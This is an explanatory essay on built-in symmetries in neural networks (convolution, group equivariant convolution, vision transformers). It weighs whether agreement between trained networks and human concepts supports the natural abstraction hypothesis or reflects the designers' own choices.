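# Built-in symmetries in neural networks and their agreement with human concepts

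## Symmetry, built-in structure and the natural abstraction hypothesis

A neural network is a computer program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes on examples. Before training starts, an engineer makes choices such as how the network's parts connect, which parts share weights and what form the input takes. These choices make some things easy for the network to learn and others hard or impossible. When a network divides the world into the same kinds of things as people do, the cause may be the world they share. But the engineer, being human, may also have made choices that favor human concepts.

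A person can recognise a cat in the left or right corner of a photograph, and so can a convolutional neural network, the standard type of image program for most of the 2010s. Both seem to have a concept of "cat" that doesn't depend on position, but engineers built this independence into the network. A convolutional network applies the same small filter, a grid of weights that responds to a pattern such as an edge, at every position in the picture. The network still has to learn what a cat looks like, but whatever it learns in one corner applies in the others.

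### Symmetry, invariance and equivariance

*Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) defines a symmetry as a transformation that leaves some property of an object or system unchanged. For the task of naming the animal in a photograph, shifting the image two pixels to the left is a symmetry. Which transformations count as symmetries depends on the task. A tissue sample can land on a microscope slide either way up, so mirroring its image does not change its meaning, but mirroring a road sign can.

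Symmetries come in groups. A group is a set of transformations in which doing one after another always gives a member of the set, and in which every member has another that undoes it. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group: a turn of 90 followed by a turn of 180 makes 270, and a further 90 brings everything back to the start. (The formal definition also asks for a do-nothing member, here the turn by 0 degrees, and for the grouping of successive steps to make no difference.)

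A network or layer f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group. For example, an image classifier that is invariant to shifts still labels a photograph "cat" after the photograph is shifted. The network or layer is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x). For example, if a program that traces the cat's outline is equivariant to shifts, shifting the photograph shifts the outline by the same amount. When the input and output are different kinds of object, such as a colour photograph and a black-and-white outline, the g on the right-hand side stands for the matching change in the output.

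Inductive bias is the broader term for anything, apart from the data, that makes a learner prefer some solutions to others. Given three points on a straight line, a learner biased towards smoothness fits that line, although infinitely many wiggly curves fit the points just as well. In *Current Symmetry Group Equivariant Convolution Frameworks for Representation Learning*, Basheer and Mishra (2024) describe inductive bias as prior knowledge or assumptions built into the model.

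Every network has some inductive bias. Even very simple architectures can approximate almost any function, but as Bronstein and colleagues point out, training still has to settle on one of the many functions that fit the examples. In simple linear problems, for instance, gradient descent, the usual training method, picks the solution with the smallest weights. A network without a built-in symmetry therefore still has some structure, only less than the same network with the symmetry.

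Engineers want built-in symmetries partly because they reduce the number of examples a network needs. If all we know about a function is that small changes in the input make small changes in the output, the number of examples needed to determine it grows exponentially with the number of input values. Even for modest inputs, it can exceed the number of atoms in the universe. If we also know that shifting a picture doesn't change its label, one labelled picture gives us the label of all its shifted copies. Early attempts at pattern recognition in the 1970s used networks without shift invariance, and Bronstein and colleagues count this among the reasons they failed.

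### The geometric deep learning recipe

Bronstein and colleagues turn this into a general method for deriving architectures. They took the idea from the mathematician Felix Klein, who proposed in 1872 to study each kind of geometry through the transformations that leave its properties unchanged. The designer first chooses a domain, the space on which the data are defined, such as a grid for a photograph, a sphere for a map of the earth, or a graph of points and links for a molecule. The designer then chooses a group of symmetries of that domain, stacks layers that are equivariant to the group, and finishes with a pooling step that is invariant to it, such as an average over all positions.

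It would be simpler to impose invariance at once, but doing so throws nearly everything away. A linear function that ignores shifts can depend only on the average of all the shifted copies of a picture, and for a photograph that average contains nothing except its mean colour. Equivariant layers keep the arrangement of the parts until the end. In the notation of the recipe, B is a linear equivariant layer, σ a simple non-linear function that acts on each value separately, P a local pooling step that coarsens the grid, and A the final pooling over the whole domain. The network is then

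f = A ∘ σ_J ∘ B_J ∘ P_{J−1} ∘ … ∘ P_1 ∘ σ_1 ∘ B_1

which one reads from right to left, with J as the number of layers.

The proof that the result is invariant is short. If layers U and V are both equivariant, then V(U(gx)) = V(gU(x)) = gV(U(x)), so the pair is equivariant as well, and by repetition so is a stack of any depth. The last step A ignores g, which leaves A(gV(U(x))) = A(V(U(x))). At no point does the argument mention the values of the weights. The output stays put when the cat moves, and this is as true of a network with random weights as of one fresh from training. (Real networks fall a little short of the ideal, because pictures have edges and coarsening the grid loses some small shifts.)

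The recipe assumes locality as well as symmetry. Each layer uses only a small neighbourhood of each point, and stacking layers lets the network detect longer-range patterns. This suits a world in which nearby things tend to belong together.

Bronstein and colleagues list the domain and symmetry of seven well-known architectures. The last column puts each symmetry in everyday terms.

| Architecture | Domain | Symmetry group | Change that the design accommodates |
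|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Grid | Translation | A pattern moves across the picture |
| Spherical convolutional network | Sphere | Rotation in three dimensions | A globe turns |
| Mesh convolutional network | Curved surface | Isometry, or rotation of local reference frames | A surface bends without stretching |
| Graph neural network | Graph | Permutation | Someone lists the points in another order |
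| Deep Sets | Set | Permutation | Someone lists the items in another order |
| Transformer | Graph with every point linked to every other | Permutation | Someone lists the inputs in another order |
| LSTM, a network for sequences | Line of time steps | Time warping | A signal speeds up or slows down |

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, also belongs in the table because it has built-in structure, as the convolutional network does. Its layers treat their inputs as an unordered collection, and engineers supply information about order or position separately. It is a useful comparison because it has much less spatial structure than a convolutional network.

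### Layers, inputs and training data

Layers are the most visible place for a designer to put structure, but the form of the input can matter as much. If an engineer presents a social network to a graph neural network as users joined by friendships, "user" is a basic unit before training begins, so it is unsurprising to find that unit in the trained network. Sensors can also influence which concepts a system forms. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the natural abstraction hypothesis, describes two systems with identical goals in the same world, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white one. Because their cameras differ, only the first can be expected to form a concept of blue.

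Designers can also introduce a symmetry through data augmentation, which means training the network on shifted, rotated or mirrored copies of each picture with the same label. The architecture doesn't guarantee this symmetry, so how well the network learns it depends on the copies. But a person still decides which changes shouldn't affect the label, and may choose to mirror tissue slides but not road signs. An experimenter who replaces convolution with a less constrained architecture but keeps the augmented data therefore removes less structure than the change in architecture suggests.

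### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis and set out a plan for checking it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). An abstraction here is a short summary of a system that keeps what matters for predicting things far away from it. Wentworth's standard example is a box of bouncing balls. Chaos soon wipes out any usable information about each ball's earlier position and speed, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box persist, and these are the quantities in the gas law. Similarly, a gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but predicting the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation.

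Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that most physical systems have such short summaries. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately-the-same summaries". The motive is that it would be much easier to specify what people want from AI systems if those systems reliably formed the same concepts as people, because people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the quantum states that make them up.

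The convergence claim makes agreement between networks and humans look like evidence. Brains and artificial networks differ in material, origin and method of learning, so if both end up with the same concept, the world they share is an obvious candidate for the cause. In one well-known case, the first layers of many image networks develop detectors for edges at particular angles and for colour contrasts, and the visual cortex has similar detectors. *Symmetry and Universality*, the abstract of a conference talk, attributes this to the symmetries of natural data and announces a proof that certain wave-like features must emerge in networks trained on tasks that require invariance to a group. The world imposes that requirement in nature, but in a laboratory it may come from the person who augments the data or writes the labels.

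Better-known evidence concerns agreement among networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different designs, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and the inputs with the most similar lists are its nearest neighbours. Their main measure of agreement is the share of nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better across a range of tasks also agreed more with one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia, and found that the better a language model predicted text, the more closely it matched the vision models.

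Huh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the representations of different networks converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend towards simple solutions. It is less clear how much the representations converge. The match between vision and language reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

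Their section on limitations adds two rival causes unrelated to the structure of reality. One is researcher bias. The AI community often aims, openly or not, to build systems that reason and perform like humans, and this could produce human-like representations "even if other kinds of intelligence are in fact possible". The other is what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which designs succeed partly because they suit the available computers, and this narrows the range of designs in use. Huh and colleagues discuss both causes in one paragraph and do not estimate how large their effects are.

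Architecture can also distort measurements of similarity between networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several common similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Many of these scores are based on the squared size of the cross-covariance. For n inputs and two unrelated representations of widths d₁ and d₂ (the number of values per input), this statistic has an expected value of d₁d₂/(n − 1) under standard assumptions, which grows with width. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 24 layers give 576 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

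To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of inputs many times, recomputed the score each time, and counted only what exceeded the shuffled results. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are neighbours survived, but agreement about the distances between those neighbours did not. Neighbour overlap, which is the main measure Huh and colleagues used, was never very vulnerable to these effects. Chance alone gives an overlap of k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, or about 1 percent for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs, whatever the width. A follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), cautions that the scores that survived differ from those that didn't in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local and global agreement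 is still open to interpretation.

### The objection from shared design

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems converge on an abstraction, this is "almost entirely due to similarities present in the systems themselves". Its example is a game on a grid of 36 pixels, in which a player earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. A program of unlimited length can list the right action for each pixel separately, but a program under pressure to be short will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". If the scoring instead rewards a white rim around a black centre, "rim" and "centre" become the useful concepts, although the grid is the same. The essay argues that if convergence requires similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, the natural abstraction hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have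 identical concepts.

A defender of the hypothesis replies in the comments that it requires the environment to be mostly the same but allows constraints and goals to differ. If capable, fairly general systems failed to converge under those differences, that would be a classic way to refute the hypothesis. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they found both concepts useful once their science was good enough. Both sides agree that comparing similar learners is a weak test of the hypothesis.

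*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes the middle position that convergence can be real and still depend on something the learners happen to share. Its analogy is sharks and dolphins, which evolved much the same shape because both need to move fast through water. But the shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look quite different.

A calculation with invented numbers makes the objection clearer. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that agreement between a network and people on some concept has a probability of 0.9 if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. The ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so someone who began at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Now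 suppose the architecture gives agreement a probability of about 0.95 whether or not the hypothesis is true. The ratio is then about 1, so the agreement is almost no evidence either way, and the same person should stay at roughly 50 percent.

The arithmetic also shows why less-structured learners are worth testing. With the first pair of numbers, disagreement has a probability of 0.1 if the hypothesis is true and 0.7 if it is false, so agreement would favor the hypothesis by a factor of 3 and disagreement would count against it by a factor of 7. Repeating a test on near-copies of the same network adds little evidence. Ten independent agreements at a factor of 3 would multiply to about 59,000, but ten convolutional networks are not independent, because once the first has agreed with people, the other nine probably will too.

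The objection applies more strongly to some points of agreement than to others, and a single network can agree with people in three ways. In the first, the network's design guarantees the agreement. The idealised convolutional network gives the same output wherever the cat is, whatever its weights, so agreement on that point has a likelihood ratio of 1.

A network's design can favour agreement with human concepts without guaranteeing it. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an example from work by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. Barely visible noise can make an ordinary classifier label an apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that people could recognise. For example, a cloud became a mountain when it gained a dark outline, with the white of the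 cloud as snow. The form of the input had pushed the network towards a concept of mountains like ours, although nobody had programmed one in.

Agreement between a network and human concepts is unforced when the network's design has no bearing on it, and colour may be an example. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text represent colour words at distances that closely match human judgements of how similar the colours look. Nothing in a language model's layers favours placing orange between red and yellow, but people wrote the text, so their perception could have influenced the model through the data. Huh and colleagues also recovered roughly the same layout from the colours that occur together in photographs. That result doesn't depend on what people wrote, but human vision could still have influenced it, because engineers matched cameras'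 red, green and blue channels to the human eye.

The main reply to the objection is that designers chose these symmetries because the world has them. Bronstein and colleagues trace the regularities they build in to the "structure of the physical world", where a cat is still a cat after it crosses the room. If that is right, the designers' choice results from the regularity that the hypothesis describes, and the network and the person agree because the same world shaped both, though it shaped the network through its designers.

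## Translation: convolution in image networks

Convolution can be derived by requiring only that a linear layer be equivariant to shifts. Descriptions of convolution usually start instead with a small filter and then note that it is applied the same way at every position.

### From shifts to convolution

Suppose a picture is a single row of n pixels with its ends joined, so that a pixel pushed off the right edge reappears on the left. A linear layer computes each output value as a weighted sum of all the input values. The weights form an n × n matrix W, where W(i, j) is the weight of input pixel j in output pixel i. Let S be the matrix that moves every pixel one place to the right. The layer is equivariant if shifting before the layer gives the same result as shifting after it, which means WS = SW.

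We can compare the two sides by applying them to a picture x. On the left, the shift has moved pixel j to place j + 1, so output i is the sum over j of W(i, j + 1) x(j). On the right, output i is what the layer computed for place i − 1, which is the sum over j of W(i − 1, j) x(j). The two sums agree for every picture only if W(i, j + 1) = W(i − 1, j). Each weight must therefore equal the one diagonally below it and to the right, wrapping around at the edges.

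With four pixels, the rows of W have to be (a, b, c, d), (d, a, b, c), (c, d, a, b) and (b, c, d, a), which leaves four free weights instead of sixteen. Every output pixel gives weight a to the input at its own position, b to the next one along, and so on, so applying W is the same as sliding one filter along the row of pixels. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Bronstein and colleagues point out that the implication holds in both directions, so one can define convolution as the linear operation that is equivariant to shifts.

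A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, and an unrestricted linear layer from one such image to another has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. Requiring equivariance to horizontal and vertical shifts reduces these to 1,024 independent weights, one for each possible offset between an input pixel and an output pixel. An engineer who chooses a 3 by 3 filter keeps nine of these and sets the other 1,015 to zero.

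The cut from 1,024 to nine comes from locality, the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Locality is separate from symmetry, since a filter as large as the picture is just as equivariant as a small one. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (Jespersen, 2026) lists the two assumptions in separate columns in a table of architectures.

The design guarantees equivariance whatever the nine weights are, but which patterns the filters detect still depends on training.

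### Strides, edges and one-pixel shifts

The guarantee holds for an ideal network, in which the picture wraps around at its edges and no layer discards positions. Real pictures have borders, where a filter needs values for pixels that don't exist. Engineers usually fill these in with zeros, a practice called padding. Most networks also shrink the picture, for instance by computing a filter's output only at every second position. The distance between those positions is called the stride.

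Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, describe a filter that responds only when part of an object is exactly in the centre of its window. With a stride of two, the filter responds when the part is on an even pixel but not when it is on an odd one, so a shift of one pixel can reduce the total response to zero. Strides multiply across layers. In InceptionResNetV2, a widely used image network, the combined stride is 60, so exact invariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in each direction, or one shift in 3,600.

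Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and moved each by a single pixel, a change people can't see. When they moved the window that cuts a square out of the photograph, three standard networks changed their top label for between 5 and 14 percent of the pictures. When they instead shrank the photograph, put it on a black background and moved it there, the networks changed their top label for between 11 and 29 percent.

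An old remedy from signal engineering is to blur a signal before dropping samples from it. This only partly solves the problem in networks, because they also contain non-linear steps. Azulay and Weiss take a row of seven pixels with one bright pixel in the middle, and a copy with the bright pixel one place to the left. After blurring and keeping every second value, the rows are (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0). Both add up to 8, so a final pooling step gives the same result for each. But if a non-linear step first keeps only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6. When Azulay and Weiss tested networks with added blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the label up to about 15 percent of the time for small pictures on a black background.

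A small network without strides, trained on the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10, was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as its counterpart with strides, at roughly 80 percent. Removing the strides takes too much computation for large pictures.

Other researchers have redesigned networks so that wrap-around shifts leave the output unchanged. A turning camera produces a different kind of shift, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested a redesigned network called AFC on shifts of this kind. They used its representation of each picture to find the most similar of 1,300 images of the same class. For about 10 percent of pictures, a one-pixel shift could change which image was found. In working networks, the architecture makes agreement with people about position more likely but doesn't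 guarantee it.

### How many examples convolution saves

In a fully connected network, each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. If it is wide enough, the network can imitate any convolutional one, because training could set the unneeded weights to zero and make the others equal across positions. But it can need many more training examples, as Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) prove for one simple task in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* Each input is a list of d random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the label records whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. To reach a certain fixed accuracy, a fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d², while the number a two-layer convolutional network needs doesn't grow with d.

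The proof uses a symmetry of the fully connected network. Each input is a point in d-dimensional space. If the initial weights come from a bell curve and the training method is ordinary gradient descent, rotating all the training and test points together doesn't change how well the network does. (Such a rotation mixes the pixel values with one another, which is quite different from turning the picture.) A network that can learn the task can therefore learn every rotated version of it from the same number of examples. Rotations in d dimensions have d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, or about 524,000 for a 32 by 32 image. Each yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit towards finding the right rotation, which is where the d² comes from. The fully connected network's symmetry is much larger than the convolutional network's, but it doesn't suit pictures.

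These rotations do affect training with Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, but reordering the pixels in the same way in every image still makes no difference to a fully connected network. For learners with this property, Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap on another task. The input is a row of d black pixels with two white ones, and the task is to determine whether the white pixels touch or have one black pixel between them. Any learner unaffected by pixel order needs at least d/10 examples to reach an average error of a quarter. A convolutional network needs at most log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples to make no errors at all, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 1,024 pixels and a 1 percent chance of failure, the convolutional network needs at most nine examples, while the other learners need more than 100.

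Both tasks suit convolution very well, because a shared local filter detects a small pattern, such as two touching white pixels, wherever it appears. The theorems therefore show how large the advantage can be when the data fit the assumptions. Li and colleagues also tried real CIFAR-10 photographs, labelled by comparing the strength of two colour channels, and the convolutional networks still did considerably better.

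### Separating locality from weight sharing

*What a Convolution Assumes*, a blog post on inductive bias, describes a simple experiment that shows how much a trained network gains from the layout of its pictures. The experimenter picks one random rearrangement of the pixels, applies it to every picture, and retrains the network from scratch. The pictures now look like noise to people. A fully connected network does as well as before, because it never had any information about which pixels were neighbours, but a convolutional network does worse, because its small filters now cover unrelated pixels. The size of the drop measures how much the convolutional network relied on the layout. On the small, already simplified digit pictures that the post uses, the drop is modest.

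The shuffle breaks both locality and shift symmetry, although it is usually presented as a test of locality. When a digit moves one pixel to the right in the original picture, its pixels move to scattered positions in the shuffled one. The drop in accuracy therefore measures the combined effect of breaking both assumptions.

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, separated them by building networks in sets of three. One network in each set was convolutional. In another, each unit had the same small window but its own weights, which keeps locality and drops weight sharing. The last was fully connected. Neyshabur did this for a deep design with eight convolutional layers and a shallow one with a single convolutional layer, and trained all of them for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10. These are the shares of test pictures that they labelled correctly:

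| Design | Local windows, shared weights (convolution) | Local windows, separate weights | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 89.79% | 86.07% | 63.62% |
| Shallow | 87.05% | 85.86% | 78.63% |

Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by 3.7 points in the deep design and 1.2 in the shallow one. Removing locality as well lowered it by a further 22.5 and 7.2 points. On this evidence, most of the benefit of convolution comes from locality, which isn't a symmetry. But Neyshabur trained every network with data augmentation, and the networks without weight sharing may have learned from the altered copies part of what weight sharing would have built in.

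### Local filters that training produced

Neyshabur then asked whether the shallow fully connected network could learn local windows without having them built in. The training method, β-LASSO, adds a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, and after each step it deletes any weight that is too small. This reduces the number of connections without favouring any particular ones. Accuracy rose from 78.63 to 85.19 percent, less than a point below the network with local windows built in. Most of the surviving weights in each first-layer filter were close together in the picture. The filters also skipped some pixels inside their windows, presumably because immediate neighbours carry nearly the same information.

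Shuffling the pixels would not have changed these accuracies, so the architecture and the penalty can't have contained information about which pixels are neighbours, and the network must have learned this from the pictures. The network did not learn weight sharing, and Neyshabur gives a theoretical reason why this sort of penalty is unlikely to produce it. Having few weights improves a bound on the network's error on new pictures, but sharing weights improves the bound only if the pattern of sharing is simple to describe. Pushing weights towards similar values doesn't by itself create such a pattern.

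Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) got closer to full convolution using artificial images in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*. They generated 28 by 28 patterns of random blobs with the same statistics at every position, and used a non-linear function to give the blobs sharp edges. The patterns fell into two classes, one with features about twice as large as the other's. A fully connected network with 100 hidden units, trained without any penalty for extra connections, told the classes apart with more than 98 percent accuracy.

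About half of the units developed local filters. Ingrosso and Goldt measured how local each filter was by dividing the sum of the fourth powers of the unit's weights by the square of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 if a unit uses a single pixel and 1/784 if it uses all 784 equally. It rose during training for the units with local filters and stayed very low for the rest, whose weights formed wave patterns across the whole picture. In further runs, the local filters had much the same shape, spread out to cover the picture, and closely resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The fully connected network had learned many near-copies of one filter in different places, which is approximately what weight sharing imposes.

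In a control experiment, Ingrosso and Goldt drew new pictures with the same correlations between pairs of pixels and the same shift symmetry, but without sharp edges. The network learned these almost as well but developed no local filters. Shift symmetry in the data was therefore not enough to produce local filters. They also depended on the edges, which are typical of natural images and involve relations among more than two pixels at a time.

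The training took a lot of data. In the runs where they compared the filters' positions, Ingrosso and Goldt used 100,000 pictures per pixel, or 40 million pictures of 20 by 20 pixels. They also say that earlier attempts to get fully connected networks to learn convolution on a classification task had worked only when researchers added a specially designed penalty.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers are the less-structured learners that engineers use in practice. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the original design, which cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. To indicate position, the network adds a list of numbers, called a position embedding, to each patch. Training sets these numbers, and nothing in the design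 makes the embeddings of neighbouring patches alike. After training on very large collections of images, these networks matched or nearly matched the best convolutional networks of the time and took substantially less computing to train.

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) measured equivariance inside image networks by comparing each layer's activity for a picture with its activity for a copy rotated by up to 15 degrees, shifted by up to 5 percent and rescaled by up to 10 percent. The equivariance score is close to 1 if a linear formula can recover one spatial pattern of activity from the other. In ResNet-101, a convolutional network, the score fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end. In a vision transformer it began at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 and ended at 0.47, so the two networks scored almost the same by the last layer.

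Lin and colleagues also removed, shuffled or randomised the transformer's position embeddings after training. The average score fell from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47, so the learned embeddings account for some of the equivariance but not most of it. A separate score for invariance stayed at 0.06 or below throughout the transformer, compared with 0.14 at the end of ResNet-101. This comparison slightly disadvantages the transformer because Lin and colleagues left out its class token, an extra element that collects information from all the patches and is a natural place for position-free information to end up. A 5 percent shift is also only 11 pixels, less than the width of a patch, so it changes what is in each patch without moving anything by a whole patch.

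Transformers do better on tests of the final representation. In Shifman and Weiss's one-pixel test, the most similar image had to stay the same under every one-pixel shift. In a second version, the label had to stay the same.

| Network | Type | Most similar image stayed the same | Label stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vision transformer | Transformer | 37% | Not measured |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 46% | 86% |
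| DINOv2 | Transformer, trained on a very large collection without labels | 62% | 93% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Recent convolutional | 66% | 94% |
| AFC | Convolutional, redesigned for shifts | 90% | 97% |

DINOv2 comes within a few points of the best ordinary convolutional network in the table and is well ahead of the older one. With enough data and training, a transformer can evidently become about as stable under small shifts as networks with built-in convolution. The redesigned network is still much more stable than DINOv2 and the ordinary convolutional networks.

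In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) made a transformer nearly shift-equivariant, as earlier work had done with convolutional networks. They identified the parts that break shift equivariance, including the cutting into patches, the position embeddings and the standard form of attention, and replaced or removed each one. They started from XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers. A random shift by whole pixels left the predicted label unchanged for 91.4 percent of pictures in the original model and 99.5 percent in the modified one. Accuracy on unshifted pictures fell slightly, from 82.0 to 81.8 percent, while training time rose from 69 to 487 hours. The lack of any gain in ordinary accuracy may be why engineers have mostly done without near-exact equivariance.

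Patches are a form of built-in locality, because pixels in the same patch enter the network together. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, removed them and gave a plain transformer every pixel as a separate input. The transformer performed very well at classifying pictures, filling in hidden parts and generating new pictures. Nguyen and colleagues don't recommend the method for practical use. A 224 by 224 picture has 256 times as many pixels as 16 by 16 patches, so the network has about 65,000 times as many pairs of inputs to relate.

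The pixel transformer has no built-in locality but applies the same weights to every pixel, whereas Neyshabur's networks with local windows had locality but no weight sharing. Both did well, so an image network can work well with only one of these assumptions. The fully connected networks, which had neither, did badly on real photographs until Neyshabur added a preference for few connections.

### What people still supplied

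Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can cite these results. If designers build in locality and shift symmetry because the world has them, then learners without this structure should tend to acquire it from data, and to some extent they do. The case is strongest for locality, because Neyshabur's network kept neighbouring pixels when it could have kept any scattered set.

Even there, data augmentation used the layout of the pictures, because shifting or rotating a picture requires knowing where its pixels are. The augmented copies therefore carried spatial information into the training data. The effect of augmentation can be large. Neyshabur quotes 58.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an earlier fully connected network trained without it and 75.12 percent for a plain one trained with it, although the two networks may have differed in other ways. In a cleaner comparison, Lin and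 colleagues found that training ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on altered copies raised the invariance score of its deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.41 and its equivariance score from 0.45 to 0.62.

There is less evidence that data alone lead to shift symmetry. Ingrosso and Goldt saw something like weight sharing appear, but they had made every position in their artificial pictures equivalent. Vision transformers process every patch with the same weights, so they have a good deal of sharing built in before they learn anything about position.

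People aim the camera, so objects appear in some positions in photographs more often than in others. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all of them were close-ups with the face in the centre. They then rated 1,000 test pictures by how closely each resembled its nearest neighbours in the training set. For the most typical pictures, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's label. For the least typical, such as a dog seen from far away among other objects, it changed the label nearly 30 percent of the time.

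Augmentation widened this range but did not remove its limits. In tests on CIFAR-10, Azulay and Weiss found that networks became stable mainly for pictures altered in the same way as the training copies, with no sign that the networks had learned to ignore position in general. The network without strides was equally stable for pictures of sizes not used in training. People recognise a distant terrier near the edge of a photograph just as easily after a one-pixel shift. The networks that had to learn their stability from photographs agree with people least on such pictures.

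## Rotation: networks built to respect it and networks that learn it

An ordinary convolutional network is equivariant to shifts but not to turns. If we turn a picture by 90 degrees and then slide a filter over it, we get the turned version of what the same filter, turned 90 degrees the other way, would have produced on the original picture. Cohen and Welling (2016) use this relationship in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. Their network gives every filter a full set of rotated copies, so turning the picture only changes which copy produces which output.

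### Group convolution by hand

A filter of two by two pixels might have weights 1 and 1 in the top row and −1 and −1 in the bottom row. Its output is high where the picture is brighter above than below. Turning it clockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives three more filters, with no new weights to learn.

Now apply all four to a small patch of a picture with brightness 5 and 3 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The first filter gives 5 + 3 − 1 − 0 = 7. If we turn the patch clockwise by 90 degrees, its rows become 1, 5 and 0, 3, and the same filter gives 1 + 5 − 0 − 3 = 3. These are the outputs of all four filters:

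| Turn of the filter | Top row | Bottom row | Output for the patch | Output for the turned patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 7 | 3 |
| 90° | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −3 | 7 |
| 180° | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | −7 | −3 |
| 270° | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 3 | −7 |

Turning the patch shifts the four numbers in the column down one place, with the last moving to the top, so the set of four outputs is equivariant. The largest is 7 in both cases, so a pooling step that keeps only the largest is invariant.

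On a full picture, each of the four filters slides over every position and produces a map of outputs. Turning the picture turns each map and moves it one place along in the order. The next layer takes all four maps as input, so each of its filters has four planes of weights, one for each orientation. The network rotates such a filter by turning each plane and moving it one place along. A filter in the second layer can therefore detect a horizontal edge above a vertical one, and its rotated copies detect the whole arrangement when it is turned.

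In symbols, let f be the input, ψ the filter and g a shift combined with a turn. The output of the layer at g is

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h)

where h runs over the pixels in the first layer, and over every combination of position and orientation in later ones. If we transform the input by u, its value at h is the old value at u⁻¹h. Replacing h by uh throughout the sum then gives Σ_h f(h) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h), which is the old output at u⁻¹g. The output has undergone the same transformation as the input. If we allow only shifts, the formula reduces to ordinary convolution.

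*Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies the method to tissue images and pools over the orientations in the final layer. Depending on the task, the network then outputs either a label that stays the same when the slide is rotated or a map that rotates with it.

### Rotated digits

Cohen and Welling tested the design on 62,000 handwritten digits, each rotated by a random angle. They used 10,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing settings and 50,000 for the final test. Their ordinary network had seven layers with 20 filters in each. In the rotation network, each filter takes four input maps for every one in the ordinary network, which would quadruple the number of weights. They therefore halved the number of filters in each layer. This halves both the inputs and the outputs of the next layer, so the two networks have about the same number of weights.

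| Network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 5.03% |
| Four rotations, pooled after every layer | 3.21% |
| Four rotations, pooled only at the end | 2.28% |

The ordinary network also trained on digits at random angles, so it could learn about rotation from the data, but its error was more than twice that of the network with the symmetry built in. The middle row shows that imposing invariance too early increases the error. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) reproduced these results with the same training procedure.

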